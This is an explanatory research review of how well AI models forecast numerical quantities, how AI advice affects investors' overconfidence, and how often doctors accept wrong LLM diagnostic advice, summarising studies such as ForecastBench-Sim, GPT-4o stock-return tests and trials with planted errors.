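A good Brier score can come from calibration, discrimination or both. Simulations help separate the two because researchers can replay the same situation many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models written reports on cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, then ran each city forward 1,000 times. If an event happened in 300 of the runs, its true probability was 30%.

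The researchers ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 would mean the more capable of any two models always forecast better, while −1 would mean it always forecast worse.

For events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, the rank correlation was +0.80. The most accurate models were mainly those whose forecasts rose and fell most closely with the true probabilities, which is a form of discrimination. The better Brier scores of capable models are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of better calibration.

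Rare events give more direct evidence. For events with an average true probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and more capable models tended to be closer to the truth. Some of this error would appear even in a calibrated model, because the researchers selected events for their low true probability, so noise in the forecasts raises the average. Noise produces the hard-easy effect in much the same way.

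Cassi has also reported that current models' yes-or-no forecasts are broadly well calibrated, and its system did not correct them afterwards. But a model that gives good probabilities on yes-or-no questions may still give poor ranges for numerical estimates.

### Scoring an upper estimate

A hospital preparing for an epidemic needs to know how many patients could arrive in a bad week, not just whether cases will rise. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for five percentiles of each quantity: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. The 90th percentile is a number that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. For a forecast q and an outcome y, the penalty is

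0.1 × (q − y) if the outcome is below the forecast

0.9 × (y − q) if the outcome is above it

Suppose one model gives 1,000 as its 90th percentile and another gives 10,000.

| 90th percentile | Penalty if the outcome is 200 | Penalty if the outcome is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 17,100 |
| 10,000 | 980 | 9,000 |

The higher forecast loses 900 more points if the outcome is 200 but 8,100 fewer if it is 20,000. If these are the only possible outcomes, the higher forecast is better on average whenever the chance of 20,000 is above 10%. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for reporting their 90th percentile honestly, as the Brier score does for probabilities.

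Scores on a yes-or-no question may not reflect the difference between these forecasts. Suppose both models also give a 30% chance that the outcome will exceed 500. If the outcome is 200, both get a Brier score of 0.09, even though one model's upper estimate was ten times the other's.

Merrill and colleagues combined each model's five percentiles into a single score, equivalent to adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They used it to score forecasts about FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations grow, fight and collapse. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury up to 210 turns ahead.

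More capable models did worse by this score on the four quantities that often fall during a game (rank correlation −0.51). They did better (+0.50) when the researchers converted the same forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions. A benchmark like ForecastBench, which has so far used only yes-or-no questions, could therefore fail to reveal the problem at all.

### Fast growth that suddenly reverses

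To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics with a standard formula:

new infections = β × susceptible people × infected people / population

Here β measures how easily the disease spreads. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow by a nearly constant percentage each day. The models received 60 days of rising numbers without a label and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Some time after those 60 days, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%, and cases peaked and declined.

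Extrapolating such a trend can produce enormous errors. A number that grows by 10% a day is almost 500 million times as large after 210 days, but no simulated population had more than a million people.

The researchers also tested several real datasets and linear growth with a sudden drop. In the table, a negative figure means that more capable models made worse forecasts.

| Data | Rank correlation of capability with forecast quality |
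|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

A sudden drop alone does not produce the effect, since more capable models still did better on linear growth when the drop was permanent (+0.70). The influenza result could easily be due to chance, which suggests that disease data alone do not produce the effect either. Merrill and colleagues attribute the result to influenza overshooting much less than measles does in its worst outbreaks. A second test, on influenza epidemics from 1919 to 1951, also found no clear effect, but only seven models produced usable forecasts.

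Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the house-price, COVID-19 and hyperinflation results reveal little about how often models fail in practice, because they chose these cases knowing that the growth had ended. This is like keeping only the cases in the earlier example where the outcome was 200, so that the lower forecast always does better. The house prices in 19 cities are also weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would be, because the cities went through the same national boom and bust.

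The measles data avoid this selection, since they cover every US state and season from 1928 to 1962 that had adequate records and more than a minimum number of cases. But the result depends heavily on three models from the French company Mistral. Leaving them out halves the correlation at 16 weeks, from −0.40 to −0.20, a correlation that could be due to chance.

### Wider ranges and larger errors

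The more capable models gave wider ranges than the less capable ones, whereas overconfident forecasters usually give narrower ranges. The ranges were wider because the more capable models followed the growth trend more closely, which raised their upper estimates, while their lower estimates stayed about the same.

More capable models' upper estimates were in one sense better calibrated. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90th percentile 90% of the time, but on average they did so only 61% of the time in FreeCiv at the longest range and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The upper estimates were generally too low, and more capable models came closer to 90% because they set theirs higher.

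They still lost more points because some of their overestimates were enormous. On the measles data, the average error was about 400 cases for the Mistral models and more than 100,000 for several others. Merrill and colleagues attribute the losses to routine seasons, when case counts stayed low. But by their own figures, only about a fifth of outcomes were below the upper estimate, so a minority of very bad forecasts probably caused most of the losses.

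Whether the more capable models were better calibrated therefore depends on the measure. A hospital that wants the actual figure to stay within its upper estimate nine times out of ten would prefer the more capable models, although none came close to that standard on measles. But a health agency that pays for every unused vaccine dose might lose more money by following those models' forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether size or later training causes the problem. They compared a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 100 simulated epidemics, forecast 210 days ahead, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and assistant training made both worse. The median error rose from about 190 to 230 for the smaller model and from 680 to 23,000 for the larger one. Neither size nor assistant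 training made much difference on linear growth. The epidemic results fit the earlier evidence that later training can harm calibration, but Meta's assistant training has several parts, and it is unclear from this experiment which one is responsible.

### Telling the model what it is forecasting

Testing models on unlabelled series may seem unfair, because a person who knew that the numbers were infections would expect them to peak. Telling the models what the numbers were often helped. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date changed the correlation between capability and forecasting performance from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models became the better forecasters. For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86, enough to remove the negative relationship.

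Some of this improvement may come from memory. If a model is told that the numbers are American house prices up to December 2005, its training data may have covered the crash that followed. In a measles test, the researchers avoided most of this problem by describing the series only as data on a communicable disease. The correlation at 20 weeks still changed from −0.50 to −0.08, which suggests that general knowledge about epidemics helps too.

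Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what was happening in each country at the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices, it wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times the actual outcome.

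General warnings had less effect than telling the model what the data were about. A warning that the trend "may or may not continue" had little effect on the COVID-19 and hyperinflation results and only partly helped with house prices. Users should therefore tell the model what the numbers represent, and also check its answer against an obvious limit, such as the size of the population.

### Whether the problem remains in newer models

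Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the May 2026 study, and much stronger ones have followed. In November, Lee and colleagues returned to FreeCiv with new questions and found the opposite relationship. More capable models made better numerical forecasts (correlation +0.59), and the relationship was positive at every distance tested. At the longest distance, 150 turns ahead, the correlation in May had been −0.36.

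Better models may not explain the difference between the May and November results. The November group still included older models from the May study, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also changed the games and the mix of questions, and compared each forecast with 1,000 replays instead of a single outcome. Any of these changes could have affected the result.

The models' ranges were still poorly calibrated. At 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. No model beat a simple rule that added the average change seen in other games to the current value, although the models had not seen those games.

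Lee and colleagues also tested the models on simulated epidemics. This time they told the models that the numbers described a disease, gave its properties and asked about only the next 20 to 40 days. More capable models did better (+0.75), but only 7 of the 24 beat a direct calculation from the standard epidemic equations. When a problem has a well-understood formula, an AI system would do better to calculate the answer than to estimate it.

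Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they act. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that its skill at conditional ones is still uncertain. Lee and colleagues tested how models update their forecasts in the strategy game FreeCiv. When a newly revealed fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten, but often by the wrong amount. Across all the facts tested, their average accuracy did not improve.

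The Forecasting Research Institute has said it will add percentile questions to ForecastBench, which would test the newest models on real outcomes. To settle whether the problem seen in May remains, researchers would have to ask older and newer models the same questions about many unrelated episodes of fast growth. They would need to choose the episodes before knowing which would reverse, so that models also got credit for following trends that continued. They would also have to report how often outcomes stayed below each upper estimate and how large the misses were, because in May more capable models missed less often but by larger amounts.

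## Whether AI advice makes financial judgement more overconfident

Investors also tend to follow trends too far. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green, 57% of investors use AI to research stocks, and around a third of those use it for final decisions to buy or sell. AI could make investors overconfident by giving forecasts that are too certain, or by making them surer of their own judgement without improving it.

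### How GPT-4o reads past returns

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by how well they would do the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on a forecasting site.

Over periods this short, returns tend to reverse slightly, but GPT-4o favoured recent winners. It gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, while the human contestants gave it about three times the weight. Both GPT-4o's rankings and the contestants' tended to run opposite to later returns. GPT-4o stated 73% confidence on average, and taking that confidence into account did not improve the forecasts.

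A simulation suggests that the model was not responding to real trends in the data. The researchers generated market returns that strongly tended to continue, had no pattern, or strongly tended to reverse. GPT-4o gave the latest month nearly the same weight in each case (6.6, 6.4 and 5.9), even though strongly reversing returns usually alternate between high and low.

The researchers also tried four additions to the prompt when asking GPT-4o whether the US stock market would rise over the next six months. Three were instructions: to think step by step, to consider a suitable statistical model, or to avoid human biases. The fourth was a summary of research showing that investors expect trends to continue and are usually wrong. The summary worked best, but it removed only about 30% of the extrapolation. GPT-4o extrapolated even though it could define extrapolation bias when asked.

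Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found much the same in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. When two stocks had equal earlier returns but one's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for that stock was about 3.9 points higher. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" widened this gap to 4.3 points, while describing the bias and telling the model to avoid it narrowed the gap to 2.3. Retraining worked better than either instruction.

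### Ranges that are too narrow

To test calibration, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 500 randomly chosen cases. They asked it for the next month's expected return and a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual return.

GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%, while the stocks returned 1.12%. Compounded over a year, these are returns of about 27% and 14%. The gap could be due to chance in this sample (p = 0.11), although it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were also significantly higher than the average of the past returns in the prompt, which was 1.38%.

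The ranges were also too narrow. The table compares them with ranges taken directly from each stock's past returns and with ranges that finance executives gave in surveys by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey.

| Source of the 80% range | Outcomes inside the range | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past returns | 78% | 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 11 points |
| Finance executives | 36% | 44 points |

The comparison is rough because the executives forecast the whole market, while GPT-4o forecast single stocks and could see past returns, which help people give better ranges. But the gap is large. An executive who adopted GPT-4o's ranges would probably become less overconfident, though a spreadsheet of past returns would help more.

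About 19% of outcomes were above GPT-4o's ranges and 11% were below them, compared with an expected 10% on each side, so the model mostly underestimated large gains. The bottom of the range would mislead an investor worried about losses less than the average forecast would. Changing the prompt did not solve either problem.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there seem to be no published results from this test for the newest models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading systems, describes the KalshiBench test, in which leading models forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made calibration worse. This differs from the lifespan test, where reasoning models did much better than chat models.

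According to the survey, an AI trading system's stated confidence often determines how much it bets. Suppose a system makes repeated bets that either double the stake or lose it. A standard formula for the best long-run growth, the Kelly criterion, is

share of money to bet = 2p − 1

where p is the chance of winning. If the system believes p is 70%, it bets 40% of its money each time. If p is really 55%, it should bet only 10%, which would make its money grow by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. By betting 40%, it instead loses about 4.4% per bet, even though it wins more often than it loses.

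A model can give a well-calibrated probability and still make an unsound recommendation. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) asked models to choose between a safe and a risky asset after showing them images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct ones. An investor might therefore do better to ask a model for the probability and make the choice without it.

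### The Nvidia experiment

An executive who asks a chatbot about a stock may not ask for a range of likely prices, and may not use one if the chatbot gives it. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Each person saw a recent chart of the price, which had risen sharply, and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to consult ChatGPT alone or to discuss the stock in small groups without it, and everyone made a new forecast.

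Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that ChatGPT users raised their price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while people in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, and people in the discussion groups became less likely to.

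The accuracy result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone was forecasting the same price.

| | New forecast | Error if the price ends at $130 | Error if the price ends at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | $145.11 | rises from $10 to $15.11 | falls from $10 to $4.89 |
| Discussion groups | $137.80 | falls from $10 to $7.80 | rises from $10 to $12.20 |

The same change in belief looks harmful if the price ends at $130 and helpful if it ends at $150. By recruiting more managers, the researchers could measure the change in belief more precisely, but they would need more stocks and more months to find out whether ChatGPT usually makes forecasts worse.

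Talking to colleagues pools several estimates, which also gave the discussion groups an advantage unrelated to avoiding AI. No group reconsidered its forecasts without either AI or discussion, so the experiment cannot show how much of either change came from having a second try.

Decimals are a doubtful measure of confidence, because a manager who writes $141.37 may be very sure of the price or may have copied a figure that ChatGPT calculated. Asking managers for a price range would have been more informative, since the researchers could have seen whether it narrowed after the consultation. The earlier test of a deliberately overconfident assistant also did not ask for ranges.

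One explanation the researchers offer is that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise forward, which would fit GPT-4o's behaviour in the stock-ranking test. But the model's general optimism could also explain the result, since fewer than 1% of its expected returns in the calibration test were negative. Repeating the experiment with a falling stock would help to distinguish between these explanations. If ChatGPT projects past trends forward, it should make people more pessimistic about that stock, whereas general optimism would still make them more hopeful.

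### Confidence in one's own ability

In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) tested whether people mistake an AI tool's ability for their own. In the first of three experiments, 264 accounting students answered questions about two companies' results. Some could question a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, some saw the same answers as fixed text, and others had no AI. The students then took a ten-question quiz and rated, from 1 to 11, how well they could analyse another company without help.

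| | Quiz score | Rating of own ability |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| AI answers as fixed text | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| AI chatbot | 6.1 | 6.7 |

Both kinds of AI help improved quiz scores. The chatbot users learned less than those who read the fixed text but rated their own ability higher. Because participants were assigned at random, the chatbot users are unlikely to have been better analysts to begin with.

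The effect is small, about half a point on the scale, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. A third experiment, with 389 people with investing experience, found a similar difference only on more complex questions, and that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.099, even on a one-sided test). The predicted effect on their willingness to invest appeared only indirectly, in Croom's analysis of whether higher self-ratings led to more willingness to invest.

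In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had 374 people make investment choices with money at stake, using a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, and the results suggest they were also more confident in their choices. The researchers had also led some participants to hold particular beliefs, and found that people could use the chatbot to confirm and strengthen those beliefs, even though the chatbot itself was not biased.

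An investor can become more confident without becoming more overconfident. Suppose an investor's 80% ranges contain the outcome half the time, and after using AI the investor gives narrower ranges that contain it 60% of the time. The investor is now more precise and less overconfident. Entering the stock market can also be a good decision for someone who had stayed out because it seemed too difficult, but that depends on what they buy. According to a summary by Evidence Investor, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found that portfolios suggested by ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had elevated risk on five measures.

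AI can also improve financial judgement when it explains information instead of predicting prices. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes research by Alex Kim and co-authors in which people forecast companies' earnings after reading either transcripts of calls with investors or AI summaries suited to their level of knowledge. The summaries improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others.

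### Stock picks with and without human correction

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, tested how much AI stock picks depend on the user's skill. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They then simulated a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest-scoring.

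The researchers prompted the model in three ways. A simple request let the model choose its method. A detailed prompt specified twelve measures, such as debt and recent price changes, and how to weight them. In the supervised version, the researchers also checked the model's answers to the detailed prompt and had it correct its mistakes.

| | Simple request | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with human correction |
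|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Stocks correctly predicted to beat or trail the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

The return from the simple request was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a persuasive answer to such a request makes an ordinary investor more confident of beating the market, the extra confidence is unwarranted. The answers also contained mistakes that a beginner could easily miss. In one case, a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG when asked about Amadeus IT Group, a different company. In another, its output acknowledged an error but still used the wrong figure.

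Most of the improvement came from the detailed prompt. Human correction added another 0.8 percentage points a month to the return, which is less than the statistical error of roughly one point in either average. Correction also did not raise the share of stocks that the models predicted correctly, so the higher return came from the few stocks in the portfolio and, over only ten months, could be luck.

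The timing could also have favoured the supervised version. The simulated purchases took place on the first trading day of each month, but corrections could continue after that day. The researchers used only information from before the month began, but they may have seen how prices were moving while deciding which answers to correct. They acknowledge that ten months is a short test and that the models changed during it. They did not ask investors how confident they were in the picks, so the study can help assess whether such confidence would be justified, but not whether AI advice increases it.

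### An experiment with many outcomes

To test whether AI makes investors overconfident, researchers would need to have them forecast many stocks, some rising and some falling. They would randomly assign each investor to work alone, to see the range that past returns imply, or to consult a current AI model. Each investor would give an 80% range before and after, and the researchers would compare how often the ranges contained the outcome. The past-returns group matters because that simple aid was better calibrated than GPT-4o.

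Suppose investors' 80% ranges contain the outcome 60% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. Researchers would need about 390 forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the outcomes were unrelated. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so it would help to ask investors how each stock will do relative to the market. The Nvidia experiment had one outcome, but monthly forecasts for forty stocks over a year would give 480.

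*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) shows that a study of this length is practical. For three months, 80 volunteers traded with pretend money at live market prices while researchers recorded what they read, what they traded and how they used a chatbot. A new experiment could add random assignment, ask participants for ranges and pay them using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. It should also include months when the market falls, because advice that makes people more optimistic will often look accurate in a rising market.

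## Whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong

Giving a doctor the final say protects patients from an AI's mistakes only if the doctor notices them. Researchers mostly study this with written or simulated cases, where they know the right answers and can compare each doctor's decision with the AI's advice. In these experiments, AI advice usually raises doctors' scores, but doctors often accept wrong advice, even after a course on how language models fail.

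### Trained doctors with and without a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, led three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had already taken a course in prompting a language model and judging its answers. The course lasted 20 hours in the first two trials.

In the first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. The doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

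GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. But LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of having the model, not the training. The abstract of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, wrongly credits the gain to the training. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors in the American trial of GPT-4 that the JAMA essay cites scored 74% without the model and 76% with it. Training may partly explain the difference in gains between the two trials, but the American doctors also had less room to improve.

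Better software can help too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 compared its analysis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%.

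### Planted errors

The Pakistani team planted errors in its second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test how doctors respond to wrong advice, which an average gain doesn't show. Forty-four doctors each received six cases with recommendations from GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

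In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors earned points towards the main score for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

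The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the errors affected only those three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. Let G be the points that right advice adds to a doctor's unaided score on a case, and L the points that wrong advice takes away. The 28-point gap is the sum of the two:

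G + L = 28

The trial cannot show how this total divides between G and L. The table gives two possibilities, assuming that all six cases respond alike.

| Compared with no AI | G = 20, L = 8 | G = 8, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right in every case | +20 points | +8 points |
| Advice wrong in half the cases | +6 points | −6 points |

Both columns show the 14-point difference the researchers found, but flawed advice helps in the first and harms in the second. Qazi's abstract mistakenly describes the fall as relative to "unassisted physicians", when both groups had AI advice.

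Even the flawed advice may have been better than none, because doctors in the first trial scored only 42.6% without AI. But scores from the two trials are not directly comparable, since the groups with ordinary GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other.

Real models are also wrong much less than half the time on cases like these, so the average loss in practice should be smaller, but doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully. Experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

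The Spanish experiment in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the comparison that the second Pakistani trial lacks. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen set of cases. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if not. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

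The 39% matters for interpreting other studies because doctors and AI systems often make the same mistake separately, so a doctor who agrees with wrong advice has not necessarily been misled by it. Some cases are deceptive to both, and in this experiment the AI also depended on what the doctor had thought to ask the patient.

Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 75% of consultations with AI, compared with 62% without it. This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary practice, because the doctors without AI were not allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

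### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In their third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light beside each recommendation.

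The rating came from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each stated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three figures. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva sets out the rule for the colours:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
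| Green | 100% |

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90% and the three models output confidence levels of 95%, 85% and 60% for a recommendation. Their average confidence is 80%, so the light is red.

Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or nearly as large as the loss from planted errors in the second trial.

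The researchers tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The light probably contributed more, because it could help doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones, while the accuracy figure was the same for every case. The 7.6 points are also an average across right and wrong advice. Researchers would need to compare scores for right and wrong advice separately to know whether red lights made doctors reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

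The warning may work less well on mistakes that models make themselves. These errors were deliberately put into the recommendations, so a second model has no reason to share them. But different models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier comparison of 71 models found, and one of the three raters here was the same model that gave the advice. If all three raters shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be orange or even green. Overconfidence would cause the same problem, because the light turns red only when the average confidence falls below the accuracy figure. A hospital could check this by running the three raters on past cases where the AI was wrong and counting the red lights.

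### Citations beside a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made without any tampering. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers multiple-choice questions and shows the passages it used. It uses Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers.

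Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, at first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one did worse. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the gain may have come from having a second try.

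To separate useful from harmful reliance, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- **Adopting correct advice:** among decisions where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the share in which the doctor switched to CORA's answer.
- **Resisting incorrect advice:** among decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

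A doctor who always follows CORA scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a doctor who always ignores it scores the reverse. The doctors in the study scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they used some judgement about when to follow CORA. But both figures differed greatly depending on whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
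|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors' resistance to wrong AI answers fell from 92% to 34.8% when passages seemed to support those answers. The passages could not have established the answers, because the answers were wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that settles the question, and that the doctors did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

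The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not randomly assign citation quality. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors who were unsure from the start may have been more likely both to find a citation convincing and to switch. If so, their uncertainty would explain part of the pattern, and removing the citations would not have prevented every switch. The researchers propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are merely relevant, or with no passage at all.

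Trusting a supported answer was also reasonable on average. In a subset of questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a citation that supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the doctors were with its help. The doctors avoided 31 of its 92 errors but gave 67 wrong answers where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. This fits the JAMA essay's argument about overruling a more accurate AI. A general warning to be more sceptical of CORA could therefore have lowered the doctors' accuracy. They would have gained more from help in telling which of its answers to doubt.

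However, the questions gave CORA an advantage because they were multiple-choice and the researchers used only those for which its search had found evidence it rated as sufficient. A doctor examining a patient can also notice things that are not in the question.

### Which explanations help radiologists

Software can also explain its reasoning without citing a source. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

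| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

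Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of possible diagnoses. When the first choice on the list was wrong, as it was in seven cases, radiologists followed it most of the time, though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning group's advantage over the diagnosis-only group came more from following right advice, and from receiving better advice, than from rejecting wrong advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had also made it more accurate.

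The researchers tried to remove this second advantage. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That restriction also removed many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference. In a separate analysis that kept every case and adjusted for whether the advice was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better.

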